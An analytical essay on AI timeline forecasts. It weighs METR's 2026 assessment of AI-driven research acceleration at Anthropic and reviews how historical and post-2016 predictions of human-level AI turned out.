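The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. HLMI, which AI Impacts' respondents put at 2042, covers every task, while SAR only has to do AI research. On Metaculus, the forecast dates for two similarly named sets of tests are three years apart.

But definitions make the gap between the TED-AI forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel harder to explain. TED-AI has to match top experts, which is mostly a higher standard than the panel's 90th-percentile professional. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's date also depends on most panellists agreeing that AGI exists, but it would be surprising if reaching agreement took them more than twenty years.

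Forecasters are also self-selected, because someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is unlikely to found the AI Futures Project or spend a career at Anthropic, and may not answer an AGI question on Metaculus. Forecasting skill doesn't explain the early dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, Lifland ranks first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, but the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a date of 2047.

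Company leaders have a reason to give early dates, since they need investors and staff to believe in what they are building. They can also have political reasons. Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. The AI Futures forecasters want a pause, and an early date makes a pause seem more urgent. Still, they published later dates in December 2025, even though those dates undermined the title of their own scenario. Metaculus rewards accuracy, but its question about the first general system doesn't close until the end of 2199, so forecasters who think AGI is far off may never receive a score.

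People inside the companies also see models before anyone else. Anthropic trained three models between July and October 2026 that it hadn't released when METR published its November report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress hadn't changed, but he thinks the internal models defeat that argument. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic had METR remove some of the important evidence before publication. Inside information doesn't always favour early dates, since Naam's picture of much slower progress comes from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures.

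Finally, the forecasters answered at different times. Both surveys are older than the Metaculus medians from late October, which came before METR's report. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months, so new evidence explains part of any gap between his forecast and an older survey. But in August 2026, before that evidence appeared, he already expected SAR about twenty years before the panel's date for AGI.

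Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about feedback. The AI Futures model assumes that once AI can do AI research, it will soon become good at nearly everything else. Survey respondents decide for themselves whether that will happen. People who agree on the date of SAR can put AGI a year or two later if they expect strong feedback, or decades later if they expect weak feedback.

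## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In November 2026 the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates to 2027, largely because of one piece of evidence that this feedback has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff use AI. If a general system would have overtaken the scan group's model in six years at the old pace, it would take three years at double the pace, which is as long as the whole project. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the report before publication, and figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is much worse at everyday research than its test scores imply.

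### What METR saw and what it could publish

A small METR team examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Zvi, the team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, and figures for the company's computing power, headcount and spending on running AI agents. The team also read staff surveys and interviewed about 15 people.

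METR estimates that by October Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed among themselves, and much of the evidence had several plausible readings. They hadn't expected to find a large acceleration. Good ideas usually get harder to find, and progress also depends on computing power, so a company would have to greatly increase some other input to speed up much.

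Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR sent it a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but it admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown rivals how to go faster.

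Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear ahead. Yet its earlier public statements were more modest than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

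The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold there. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

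### Turning test scores into a rate of progress

METR's main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines easy and hard tests, so it can distinguish between models that all get nearly full marks on the easy ones. To measure a change of pace, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and compares the slope before and after some point. For example, if a company's models gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress became 1.9 times as fast. METR estimated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

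Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on Epoch's index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The horizon would then double every six months at 10 points a year, and every three months or slightly longer at 19 points a year.

The estimated speed-up depends on which models the analyst includes. A document Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

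The estimate also depends equally on the old slope and the new one. If Anthropic's models would normally have gained 13.5 points a year before October 2025, instead of 10, then 19 points a year is only 1.4 times as fast. METR lists this among the ways it could be wrong, since Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Months earlier, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raised a similar doubt in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that Anthropic had been behind on the index and might just have caught up. A company that is catching up can copy methods that others have shown to work, so it can't expect to keep that pace once it leads.

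When Todd wrote, the evidence was mostly one model, Mythos Preview, which looked like six months of progress in two months. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up or an unusually large training run. Since then, Anthropic has finished three more models that continue the faster trend, so chance is a much weaker explanation. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Catching up is still possible, and the drop to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models is some evidence for it.

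Another weakness is that the tests consist mainly of tasks that a computer or a language model can mark, and METR isn't sure how far the acceleration extends to messier work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes written by AI agents that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. A model's score on an index can therefore rise faster than the amount of usable work it produces.

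### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling staff output

An AI that makes researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by much less than 1.7 times, because models also improve when the company trains them with more computing power. Suppose that half of past progress came from computing power and half from better software, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast, since half of 1 plus half of 2.4 is 1.7.

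Better software depends on computing power as well as staff, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve 2.4 times as fast, without more computing power for experiments, takes 2.4 squared, or nearly six, times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take four to nine times as much labour.

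"Six times as much work" is a stronger claim than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up would mean AI tools helped the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour that passed. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

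The same arithmetic turns estimates of staff productivity into estimates of overall progress. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers thought Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model claimed it made them about 12 times as productive on average.

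| Staff speed-up from AI | Overall progress if software was half of past progress | Overall progress if software was two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt, on Mythos Preview) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff, on Mythos Preview) | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times (Anthropic staff, October 2026) | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

Cotra thinks the claim of 12 matches METR's result surprisingly well. She thinks doubling progress now requires speeding up staff perhaps 10-fold, which is above her original range, because several months of faster research have used up the easier ideas. She gets the 10 by assuming that AI has doubled progress and working backwards, so it isn't a separate measurement. If experiments matter more than she assumes, so that software progress rises with the cube root of labour, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would take about 14 times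 as much work instead of six.

The staff's own figures are poor evidence. They come partly from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Todd also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

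Experiments can underestimate how much AI speeds up work if they leave out the tasks where it helps most. A later METR trial set whether developers could use AI on each task, and some developers held back the tasks where they most wanted to use it. One told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Lines of code are also an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that the increase still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold or threefold speed-up is well short of the tenfold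 speed-up that Cotra's argument needs.

### AI on everyday research tasks

The best evidence against a very large speed-up comes from OpenAI and Google. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often AI completed tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google followed with a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI updated its figures in November with more detail and a revised method. Naam's 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google come from these figures. Estimates from benchmark scores would be about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google.

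Both kinds of figure may be accurate, because benchmark tasks are well specified, while the company figures cover whatever researchers asked for. The researchers' familiarity with their own code explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

A horizon of 16 minutes can still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher gives an AI a 16-minute task and spends two minutes explaining it and checking the result. The AI fails one time in five, and the researcher then does the task by hand. Each task takes the researcher about five minutes on average, so they finish these tasks three times as fast. If such tasks fill half the working day, the researcher gets through 1.5 times as much work. By Cotra's method, that would make overall progress only 1.1 or 1.2 times as fast. The gain would be larger if the researcher also tried longer tasks, where an AI that fails half the time can still be worth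 using.

Getting from there to a tenfold staff speed-up is much harder. Todd points out that if AI automates less than half of researchers' work, their overall speed can't double unless they switch to projects that suit AI better. For a tenfold speed-up, the work people still do has to fit into a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. That seems unlikely if AI fails at a fifth of 15-minute tasks, although running many agents at once and discarding the failures would help.

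Anthropic's unreleased models could be much better at research than the models behind OpenAI's and Google's figures. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam says it is irresponsible to redact so much while claiming that AI may soon double the pace of progress. For now, his analysis is strong evidence against a tenfold speed-up of staff, but much weaker evidence against some acceleration at Anthropic.

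Even at Anthropic, AI works mostly as an assistant. The Indian Express reports that people remain in control of the research, though METR saw some signs that AI working entirely on its own will soon contribute more. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprints, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. An assistant that needs direction can still save a research team a lot of time, but the hours people spend directing it limit how much the team can speed up.

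### More money or better AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72), which is the figure the AI Futures forecasters used. But if progress is actually 1.4 times as fast, the same 80% share means AI alone would make it only about 1.3 times as fast, and a staff speed-up of less than threefold would be enough to produce that.

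Naam reports a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, but higher spending on experiments, data and staff could speed up a company's progress even if AI did none of the research.

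The two explanations overlap because Anthropic pays to run the AI agents its researchers use. If it doubles the number of agents and research speeds up, an economist can correctly say that spending rose, and METR can correctly say that AI did the work. They would disagree about what happens next only if most of the money was spent on something other than agents. A company can't keep accelerating its spending forever, but better AI might keep speeding up research on the same budget.

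METR is better placed to judge than outsiders because it saw Anthropic's headcount and computing records. However, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check them. It is reasonable to believe METR that AI is a large part of the cause, but it would be unwise to base a forecast on the difference between 80% and 50%.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

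A single speed-up brings human-level AI closer, but forecasts that superintelligence will soon follow depend on the speed-up continuing to grow. In a July 2026 METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented a paper that models how AI might speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than further improvements get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the research effort available. If each improvement of the same size takes three times as much effort as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. If it takes only 1.5 times as much effort, it takes three-quarters as long, and progress keeps accelerating.

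A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the acceleration. In Cotra's formula, doubling the labour without adding experiments multiplies total research effort by only about 1.4. If the next improvement needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it would take slightly longer, and the acceleration would fade even though the AI had become twice as useful. A company could prevent this by buying more chips, but then the feedback would depend on its budget and on how fast factories can make chips.

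Cotra says that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her argument about easy ideas running out also weakens that forecast, because AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it says it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of those bottlenecks.

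The scan group has more reason to plan for the current speedup than for one that grows rapidly. Even research at twice the old pace matters a great deal to a three-year project, if skill at coding and AI research carries over to reading scans.

### Which missing figures would settle it

METR has already seen some of the figures that would settle these disagreements. The most useful would show how much computing power Anthropic has needed each year to reach the same test score. If that amount has been falling two or three times as fast since October 2025, better software is driving the acceleration, as Cotra assumes. If the rate has hardly changed, the higher scores probably came from something else, such as more training on the kinds of task in the index.

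Monthly data on each team's spending on staff, experiments and AI agents would test Imas and Garicano's explanation. If research sped up most in the teams that began using agents heavily, while their headcount and computing power grew as before, that would be strong evidence for METR's view. If every team sped up when its budget rose, whether or not it used many agents, Imas and Garicano's explanation would be better supported.

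McCandlish has promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's analysis of how fast it is progressing. The report could include AI's success rate on tasks of each length that staff give it, as OpenAI's does. Researchers could then see whether Anthropic's models are far better at everyday work or whether its index makes similar models look better than they are. Two of Anthropic's main rivals have already published such figures, so it would have trouble arguing that publishing its own would show others how to catch up.

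## How predictions made before 2016 turned out

AI researchers have predicted human-level machines before, and some of those predictions were badly wrong. Some people will dismiss a date like 2027 for that reason. But people often misquote the most famous predictions and have mostly forgotten the cautious ones from the same years.

### The famous dates

In November 1957, Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, gave a talk to a society of operations researchers. The two published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk's four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics found to have real aesthetic value,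 and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 or 1965 | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | AI sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
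| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer matches the human brain | 2010 | Right about speed, wrong about intelligence |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the outside | First date missed |
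| Ray Kurzweil, quoted in 2012 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028 | Not yet settled |

A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed at the chess prediction when it was new, because he knew too much about the game. Early AI researchers thought that whatever made a great chess player was the core of human intelligence, according to a 1983 book quoted in Muehlhauser (2016). A champion program wouldn't have given them that core even if it had arrived on time. The AI Futures Project's forecasters make a similar inference from skill at AI research to skill at nearly everything. Their inference is safer, because an AI that is good at AI research, unlike a chess program, can help build its successor.

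Simon wrote that machines would be technically capable of any human work within twenty years, and they weren't. People usually date this forecast to 1965, as RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment. That is a weak defence, because people would still have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at all of them.

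Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before that had happened. He may never have made the prediction that people most like to quote. In a 1970 article for Life magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher whom Darrach had interviewed said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

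In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that human-level AI was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that somebody would build such a machine within a century, which he thought only more likely than not. In 1962 he described how researchers would do it. They would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach a baby's and a little more to reach a baby Newton's, and then teach the machine to design better ones. By 1970 he had moved his central date to 1994, which was 24 years away, compared with 20 years for his 1959 guess.

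Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in computer speed until it reached that level. Supercomputers reached it before 2010, but nobody knew what program would make them intelligent. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) object in *How We're Predicting AI* that such forecasts treat AI as a matter of "grind", meaning steady work and money, without showing that it needs no new insight. The objection applies less strongly to forecasts from METR's time horizons, because a time horizon measures what AI can do and not just how fast its hardware runs.

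The last three forecasts in the table can't yet be fully judged. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of dates, but the title of *Just 50 years?*, a forum discussion of his forecast, includes only the most likely year, 2025. As with Kokotajlo's forecast, a miss in the most likely year would be only weak evidence against the forecast as a whole.

### What the early field believed

Simon and Minsky didn't persuade everyone. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and admitted he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait.

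Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought Pierce's position was sound. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component had a simple, describable job, which fairly describes a modern neural network. He was right on both counts when he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came, and that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two.

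There is better evidence about the wider field in Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Donald Michie, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser takes the percentages from Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*:

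- 27% expected it within 20 years.
- 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years.
- 42% expected it to take more than 50 years.

The fifty years ended in 2022, so more than half the respondents were too optimistic and about four in ten were right. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that their median of 50 years was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. That comparison is rough, because respondents seem to have had no option between 20 and 50 years, and someone who expected AI in 35 years may have picked 50. The respondents had watched about fifteen years of slow progress, so the poll doesn't show what researchers believed in 1957. Michie wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting how fast AI would develop.

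Some doubters were also wrong. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that computers couldn't translate because translation takes intuition. He also seemed to argue that machines couldn't learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers. Michie was careful about dates but surer about methods, and thought that only knowledge-based systems could solve machine translation. Today's translation programs instead learned from huge amounts of text, though they arguably acquired the knowledge by doing so.

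The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the best-known doubter. He wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to one. His statement described existing programs and, as RealClearBooks notes, was true when he wrote it, but people often retell it as a prediction that computers would never play well. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the original report he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

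### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason to expect bad forecasts. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone forecasting the first human-level AI gets no feedback until it arrives.

To check, they used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the middle answer from a group. If a forecaster dated only superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

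Expert predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. AI was between 16 and 25 years ahead in 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones. The waiting times in the two groups looked almost identical to each other and to those of 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts did better than laypeople, and suspected that recent forecasts had the same faults as the failed ones. They found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

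Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with laypeople rested on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they had apparently misread a column that recorded how people reached their predictions. The label "expert authority" covered experts who relied on intuition and laypeople who relied on experts, while an expert who used a model was counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the Life journalist, appeared among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by occupation.

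| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Predictions therefore still cluster around twenty years ahead in every group except the last, but much more strongly among people trying to build AGI than among other AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which excludes duplicates and survey results, leaving 65 predictions, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more, or people who expect early success may be more likely to choose AGI research. With only 13 people in one group and 16 in the other, the data are too limited to show which explanation is right.

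AI Impacts also rejects the argument from failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people forecast AI in ten, twenty and thirty years respectively. By 2011, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts. Short forecasts are overrepresented among the failures because they come due first, even though forecasting habits never changed. So if the failures resemble the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, habits probably did change. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares earlier and later predictions directly. Those made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, but all six made before 1980 put it closer than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

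### One boom in general AI

Muehlhauser found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when prominent researchers widely expected human-level AI within a few decades. He was checking the common view that the field has repeatedly overhyped AI, and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic. After that period, researchers were much more careful. The collection contains three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were based on trends in computing power.

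The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow AI. One expert system, which helped configure orders for new computers, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where they warned that expectations had risen too high. That year Fortune wrote that a diagnostic system better than any doctor was a fantasy, still years away. Investors have been too optimistic about projects like the scan group's, so the group can't cite the history of hype only against general AI.

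Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have shared the early optimism. He thinks he might have if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's. He admits he can't be sure, since he knows what happened next.

He warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collected predictions. Of the 65, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists or one series of interviews. The sample is also small. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including surveys.

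### From old mistakes to present dates

The failed predictions are good evidence that a confident date isn't reliable just because a brilliant AI researcher gave it. Simon later won a Nobel prize, and he and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time. The failures are much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

A forecaster's repeated failures can be a good reason to ignore their forecasts, but they are no reason to believe the opposite. Suppose someone has announced every year since 1957, without looking at any evidence, that human-level AI will arrive within twenty years. If it arrives in 2030, the first 53 announcements will have been wrong and the last 20 right. By 2010, the failures would have shown that this person's forecasts were worthless, but anyone who inferred from them that AI was more than twenty years away would have been wrong.

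Repeating "twenty years" can be reasonable. If the chance of achieving human-level AI were 3.4% every year, the chance of achieving it within twenty years would always be about even, and a sensible forecaster would keep giving the same answer until it happened. AI Impacts makes this point more generally, and counts the similarity of old and new forecasts as only weak evidence against them.

The list of failures is also bound to be one-sided, because nobody can prove that a forecast was too late until human-level AI exists. In about 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked around ten AI specialists how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) reports that, leaving out subfields where machines had already passed people, nearly all the answers were below 10%. At that pace, reaching human ability would take more than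 200 years in total. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, that estimate will have been further off than any of Simon's.

Forecasts that give probabilities are easier to judge fairly. In seven of the surveys from before 2016, respondents estimated when human-level AI would have a 10% chance of existing, and the median answers ranged from 2020 to 2028. Five of the seven median dates had passed by the end of 2023 without human-level AI, which is what someone who gives it a 10% chance should expect.

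The record also overrepresents optimistic predictions, because histories of AI repeat Simon's chess prediction far more often than Shannon's caution, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that relying on voluntary public statements makes median dates less than a decade too early, and that optimism among people who choose to work on AI makes them earlier by around two decades. Both estimates are rough guesses from little data. They are a reason to widen the range around an AI company's 2028 forecast and move some of the probability later, but not to add thirty years to the forecast.

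Anyone who had planned around the early predicted dates could have lost a lot. Michie describes DENDRAL, a program that by 1973 identified certain classes of organic compound better than postdoctoral chemists did. If its developers had stopped work because Simon expected machines to do every job by 1985, chemists would have gone without a useful tool while waiting for a general one that didn't come.

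Armstrong and Sotala suggest that forecasters get the feedback they lack by predicting smaller steps along the way and checking those first. Simon did this by accident when he made his chess forecast. By 1967 he could see that the forecast had failed, 13 to 18 years before his deadline for machines that could do any human work.

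## How forecasts made since 2016 turned out

Since 2016, forecasters have made many of the kind of smaller predictions that Armstrong and Sotala recommended, such as what score AI would reach on a particular exam by a particular date. Enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts against what happened.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers about HLMI and 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. They estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, compared the median answers with what AI companies had publicly achieved by February 2023. By his reading, respondents had expected about nine of the 32 tasks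 to be feasible by then, and ten were.

The total was so close partly because errors cancelled out. Researchers had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by then, but AI had managed only four. The other four were winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry as well as a person. AI managed six other tasks earlier than expected, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, which researchers had all expected to take about ten years. AI had progressed faster than they expected in language and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

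Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they had no strong bias in either direction. But 0.21 isn't impressive, because someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored the same, although nobody could have known that share in 2016. Levermore's method probably made the researchers look slightly worse than they were, because he rounded their probabilities down instead of estimating the values in between.

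### Mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would have on each of four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

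| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

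The forecasters had thought the MATH and MMLU results very unlikely. When Steinhardt first saw their forecast that AI would pass 50% on MATH by 2025, he thought it was surprisingly high, but AI passed 50% three years early.

A model called Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If Minerva had come out a day later, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic, so a longer-range forecast is a better test. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50.3% by then, even with four more years.

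Steinhardt thought most AI researchers, including himself, would have done even worse, so he registered his own forecasts for the following year. By June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was slightly above his median for MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranks himself and Metaculus first, well ahead of Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts, on only two questions, but he had published his reasoning in advance. Forecasters can evidently correct a bias within a year of noticing it, so it is risky to assume that today's forecasts are too slow because those of 2021 were.

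### A gold medal in mathematics

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, including four about AI's performance on tests.

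| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

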